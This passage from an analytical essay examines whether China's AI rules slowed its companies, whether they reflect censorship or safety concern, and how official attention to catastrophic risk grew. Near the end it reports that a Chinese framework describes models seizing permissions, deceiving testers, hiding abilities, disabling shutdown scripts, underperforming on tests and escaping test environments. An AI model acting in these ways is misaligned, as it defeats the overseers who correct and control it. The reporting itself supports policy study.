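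### Catching up despite a cost

The objection about cause applies even if China's rules are heavy and closely resemble American ones, because China's progress reflects everything that affected its companies, not only regulation.

Suppose, for example, that Chinese companies start 14 months behind. Regulation sets them back two months, while everything else gains them ten, so the gap narrows by eight months, to six. Without the rules, it would have narrowed to four. Someone who sees only the fall from 14 months to six cannot work out how much delay the rules caused. The gap would also have narrowed by eight months if the rules had caused no delay and everything else had gained eight months, or if the rules had caused a six-month delay and everything else had gained 14.

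A two-month delay could also matter more to the leader. If American companies led by six months, lost two to new rules and gained nothing to offset the delay, their lead would fall to four. China's experience can't rule this out, because China had a great deal to offset its losses.

Talent was one such advantage. The China analyst Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese researchers made up as much as half of those at leading AI conferences in 2022. Another was distillation, which let Chinese companies learn from American models. Chan considers it serious but says it can improve a model only so far, and that Chinese companies have published real innovations of their own. These companies also had public money and a protected home market. Zhang notes that at least 17 city governments promised vouchers to help start-ups pay for computing power, and that in early 2023 the authorities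 stopped Tencent and Ant Group from offering ChatGPT on their platforms. A Chinese company waiting months for approval therefore had less reason to fear losing its users to OpenAI.

All of these could hide harm from regulation. Chip controls could instead make the rules look more harmful than they were, because the controls held Chinese companies back over the same years. Singer and Sheehan judge that the first controls, in October 2022, had only a modest effect, since companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the limits. Later controls seem to have hurt more. China's remaining lag may therefore be due to US chip controls rather than the CAC's rules.

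If Beijing tightens its rules when its companies are doing well, heavy regulation and strong companies will tend to appear together even if regulation does nothing to help them, because the companies' strength would be one cause of the rules.

Measuring the burden of the rules would require comparing similar companies. The Interim Measures make this possible in principle, because they cover services for the public and exempt much of the work that companies do for business customers. A researcher could compare the two groups before and after August 2023 on how often they released models and how good the models were. The results would still need careful interpretation, since some companies moved into industrial applications to escape the rules, and these may have been the weaker ones. Sheehan offers no such estimate. His evidence on this point consists of launch delays and changes of plan,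 which show that the rules burdened companies but not by how much.

Opponents of regulation also have trouble measuring its effect on AI. *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, reports that Meta devoted 590,000 engineering hours to complying with the EU's Digital Markets Act, equal to 355 engineers working full time for a year. That is a real burden, but the Act is a competition law for large platforms, and the figure does not show that compliance delayed or worsened any AI model.

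### Which versions of the claim survive

The broad claim is that a country with binding AI rules cannot keep up. Zhang's objection defeats it unless China's rules are binding in name only, and the requirement for approval before launch shows that they are binding in practice. Beijing softened its rules over the policy cycle but kept them. China's rules differ in target from US rules, and it is hard to tell how they affected its progress, but China gained ground while it had binding rules of some kind, which contradicts the broad claim.

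None of the four objections refutes the claim that a particular rule would cause a harmful delay. Zhang's evidence suggests that light enforcement helped to keep delays short, and the April 2023 draft is a good example of a rule that would have caused months of delay. A pause on development would cause a longer one. Given the causal objection, China's success cannot show that any of these delays would be harmless, although the objection doesn't show that they would be large.

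The claim that American rules would handicap only American companies partly holds. Zhang's account supports it where Chinese regulators and courts are more lenient than American ones. Beijing has also eased its rules when it felt behind, which gives the claim some support. The claim is strongest as an objection to a one-sided American pause, because China has no equivalent. It is a weak objection to testing before public release, where Chinese companies already face stricter requirements, though it is unclear how much those requirements have set them back because their effect is hard to separate from other causes.

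## Whether the rules show concern for safety or only political control

China's reasons for regulating hardly matter to whether regulation slows companies down. A bank of 2,000 test questions takes the same time to write whether officials want to prevent dissent or disasters.

China's reasons for regulating AI matter more for a different argument, that the United States should not limit dangerous AI because China never would. Rules made purely for censorship would show that the Communist Party will give something up to protect its power. They would be weak evidence of whether it would also hold back a profitable model that could help someone build a weapon or that could escape human control. If the rules came partly from concern for people's safety, such limits seem somewhat more likely.

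### How the first rules came about

Sheehan describes Chinese rule-making as a "policy funnel" with four layers. It starts with a change in the real world, such as a new technology or a public scandal. Xi Jinping's priorities and Party ideology then shape how officials understand the problem and which solutions they can consider. Scholars, journalists, companies and think tanks debate solutions in what Sheehan calls the "world of ideas", and the Party and state bureaucracies turn some of their proposals into rules. In practice, proposals move back and forth between the layers. As of 2023, Sheehan saw no sign that Xi had personally managed the AI rules the way he managed the Covid lockdowns.

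Sheehan also ranks the goals behind the rules. The first is information control, because the Party sees it as a basis for political and social stability. The second is dealing with AI's social, ethical and economic effects on people in China, and the third is helping China lead the world in AI. He treats leadership in AI regulation as a minor bonus.

Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, followed individual provisions back to their origins. The recommendation algorithm rules began with a dispute over Toutiao, a ByteDance news app that used an algorithm to choose stories for each reader. By 2016 it was China's most popular news app. That December ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told a business magazine that Toutiao did not need an editor-in-chief and should not push values on its users. The People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, published a rebuttal the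 same month. In September 2017 its website published attacks on recommendation algorithms three days in a row. The following April the CAC made app stores stop offering Toutiao for three weeks, and Zhang apologised in public.

Some of the complaints were about real harm, such as deceptive medical advertising. But Sheehan concludes that losing control of the news troubled the Party most. It had always been able to hold a person responsible for featuring a story, but Toutiao used an algorithm to choose stories according to readers' interests instead of the Party's.

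The same rules protect couriers' pay and rest for a different reason. In September 2020 the magazine Renwu published an investigation of food delivery, which employed about six million couriers. Algorithms set such short delivery times that couriers ran red lights and rode against traffic, and some died. The magazine drew on years of research by Chinese sociologists. Its story spread widely, and state media joined in the criticism. Advisers who worked on the rules told Sheehan that the investigation was the reason for the provision on workers.

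The provision had some effect. An engineering manager at one of the delivery companies told Sheehan that changing the algorithm had become a top priority. Meituan, one of the two dominant companies, said in its registry filing that it calculates four delivery times and uses the longest. Sheehan adds that couriers still seem to face gruelling conditions.

The deep synthesis rules go back to a viral video from February 2019, in which someone replaced an actress's face in a 1994 television drama with that of another star, Yang Mi. The video started an argument about copyright, actors' incomes and the right to control one's own likeness. Within months legislators had amended the civil code to ban such fakes. In August a face-swapping app called Zao caused another outcry, and by November the CAC and two other bodies had rushed out a rule requiring labels on fake audio and video.

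Tencent had reason to worry about the direction of regulation, because its film, games and streaming businesses could all use AI-generated material. In May 2020 its research institute argued that "deepfake" was an "amateur and unscientific" name for such material and proposed "deep synthesis" instead. The term had never appeared in Chinese state media, but the CAC put it in the title of its draft rules in January 2022. This may have backfired on Tencent, because the institute had used the term to cover much more than face swaps, including generated text, and the regulators adopted the broad definition along with the name.

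Outsiders also helped draft the rules. The CAC may consult more than a hundred experts on a single regulation and ask some of them to write parts of it. Other ministries add their own concerns. For example, a ban on using algorithms for unfair competition appeared only in the final version of the recommendation algorithm rules, most likely at the request of the market regulator that co-signed them. Sheehan's history supports his ranking because the Party's worries about online content prompted both sets of rules, and others then used them to address their own problems.

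### The case for political control

A sceptic can accept all of this and still think that political control explains nearly all of the rules. The recommendation algorithm rules require companies to "actively transmit positive energy", and the deep synthesis rules require them to "adhere to the correct political direction". The CAC first targeted news feeds and fake videos, which affect what the public sees, but few people would call them the most dangerous uses of AI.

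Even the help for couriers fits this view. The CAC is unusually sensitive to public anger because it monitors and censors online discussion. In early 2021, while officials were considering how to protect couriers, police arrested one of the couriers' prominent organisers. Sheehan describes this as a standard response to social problems in China, where the state arrests protest organisers and then deals with what made the public angry. He also notes that the rules protect citizens from companies but not from the state. If protecting users is mainly a way to keep order, the Party has little reason to restrict a dangerous model until the public is angry about it.

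Chen Yixin, the minister of state security and China's top intelligence official, gave the sceptics new evidence on 13 September 2026 when he published an essay on the risks of AI in a magazine run by the CAC. *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, lists his six risks. They are threats to political security, more powerful cyberattacks, spying and data leaks, the use of technological monopolies to hold other countries back, strain on social governance, and changes in warfare.

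Chen put political security first. He wrote that "hostile forces" could use deepfakes, generated text and automated accounts to spread rumours and division, and that this could "directly threaten China's political security, institutional security and ideological security". *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard, concluded that he saw the risks mainly in terms of political control, technological sovereignty, foreign threats and rivalry between states. None of his six headings is about an AI that escapes human control.

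But Chen's job is to look for threats to the regime, and his ministry did not sign either of the first two sets of rules. On 1 September, Wang Lihong, deputy head of the CAC's Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau, had given a rather different list, reported by the Chinese technology site 钛媒体 in *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026). Wang's five risks were technical weaknesses that are hard to eliminate, leaps in capability that bring an extreme risk of losing control, fast-changing applications, misuse, and "technological hegemony". Sheehan believes Wang's bureau drafted the 2023 generative AI rules, so Wang's list is probably a better guide to the regulators' thinking than Chen's.

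A government preoccupied with its own survival would also have reason to guard against catastrophic risk, which sceptics assume it would neglect. An AI that nobody could control would threaten the Party along with everyone else.

### What *anquan* refers to

The language of official texts makes motives harder to judge. When officials call for AI *anquan*, they may mean protecting models from hackers, keeping out forbidden political content, defending the nation or preventing a catastrophe. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) translates the word as "safety/security" where the context leaves its meaning unclear.

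"Controllable" is also easy to misread. Party leaders have called for years for AI that is "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", which English readers could easily take as a warning about machines that disobey people. Sheehan thought, from the context, that the phrase referred to national security and China's control over its own technology.

Context can sometimes show what "safety" means in a Chinese policy document. In July 2024 the Party published the decisions of its Third Plenum, a meeting held about every five years to set economic and social policy. They included a call for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". This appears in a passage on public safety, after disaster relief, food and drug safety, and biosecurity, while a separate section deals with AI-generated content. Sheehan inferred that the leaders were thinking of large-scale dangers to the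 public, not censorship.

It is less certain which dangers they meant. An official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and international relations, whereas a later People's Daily article called for research into "frontier safety technology" for large models. The plenum decision set tasks for officials but did not bind companies, which take on duties only when a ministry turns such instructions into rules. The same is true of the guidance on AI that the Party and government issued in October 2026.

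### Binding rules against harm to users

China has since added two sets of binding rules that are mainly about everyday harm. The labelling rules, in force since September 2025, require companies to mark AI-generated material with visible labels and hidden ones in the file's data. The labels help people spot fraud and impersonation. They also help censors find and trace fabricated news, so the rules serve information control too.

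In April 2026, regulators issued rules on humanlike companions, chatbots that people treat as friends or partners. These rules are harder to explain as censorship. The emotional profiling in the December 2025 draft could save lives, but it would also give companies very intimate records about their users.

The companion rules are the best evidence that Chinese regulators are willing to burden AI companies for reasons other than politics, but they are much weaker evidence that regulators are concerned about catastrophic risk. A government can protect lonely or suicidal users without believing that AI might kill millions of people, and without restricting what the most capable models can do.

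### Catastrophic risk

In China, concern about an AI catastrophe spread first among leading scientists. In 2021 Wen Gao, the director of a major AI laboratory, co-wrote a paper on systems that improve themselves until they far exceed human abilities. The paper argued that without countermeasures, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". Gao has led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Party's top leadership. In October 2023 Andrew Yao, perhaps China's most respected computer scientist, joined Western researchers in warning that unchecked AI could lead to human extinction. Sheehan considers such warnings important because senior scientists often have more influence on policy in China than in the United States, where company executives tend to dominate the debate.

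Official language changed over the same years. In 2021 a committee advising the science ministry called for keeping AI "always under human control" in a set of nonbinding ethical norms. Xi used nearly the same words in an international initiative in October 2023. A few weeks later China signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement from a summit in Britain on the risks of frontier models. But the declaration placed no new requirements on its signatories, and Sheehan noted that China may simply have wanted to keep its place in international negotiations.

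In 2024 Sheehan wrote that a Chinese counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes would be an especially strong sign of concern. China founded one in February 2025, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a list compiled by MIRI, an American group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The body's leaders include Yao. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw it as a possible way for countries to work on shared catastrophic risks despite their rivalry. MIRI also quotes a July 2026 speech in which Xi called for measures "to forestall loss of control". MIRI compiled the list to show that China is willing to cooperate, so it leaves out most of the evidence to the contrary.

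On 14 September, the day after Chen's essay, the government issued a much more detailed official document, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) reports that it was released at a national cybersecurity event in Jinan. TC260, the standards committee behind the content tests for chatbots, wrote the framework under the CAC's guidance.

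The committee warns in the preface that AI is already showing signs of recursive self-improvement, in which systems help make themselves more capable, and that progress may outrun people's ability to predict and control it. It later describes models that take system permissions without authorisation, deceive testers, hide their abilities or refuse instructions. It cites industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, deliberately did worse on tests, or broke out of a test environment into real computer systems. One of the framework's five principles, on preventing loss of control, repeats a passage of Xi's July speech almost word for word.

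*Anquan* means more than censorship in these passages. The framework also covers more familiar concerns, listing models that produce illegal content among the risks and classifying foreign export controls as a danger to the supply chain. It describes promoting AI innovation as the first priority.

The framework is not binding, and the committee describes its aim as building consensus on how to manage the risks. The framework includes voluntary guidelines for developing models, a stage that the Interim Measures do not cover. On catastrophic risk, the committee promises only to study guidelines on which everyone could agree.

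That promise suggests that China was still some way from requiring tests for catastrophic risk. In August 2024 Sheehan had said regulators might add such tests later, using evaluations that Chinese laboratories were already developing. The content tests under the Interim Measures do not check whether a model can break into a power grid or copy itself to another computer, whereas California's SB 53 already covers loss of control.

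In November, the Party journal Qiushi went further than the framework by warning about human survival. It described an "intelligence explosion" in which AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect of it. Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet, according to jacquesthibs, who adds that some may read it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Most Chinese policymakers still seem less alarmed. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that they largely regard AI as powerful but governable.

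The CAC already keeps chatbots offline until they pass its content tests. If Chinese officials became more alarmed about AI's dangers, the CAC could add tests for hacking or weapons-related abilities. But these would do little about a model that escaped from a laboratory before anyone submitted it for approval.
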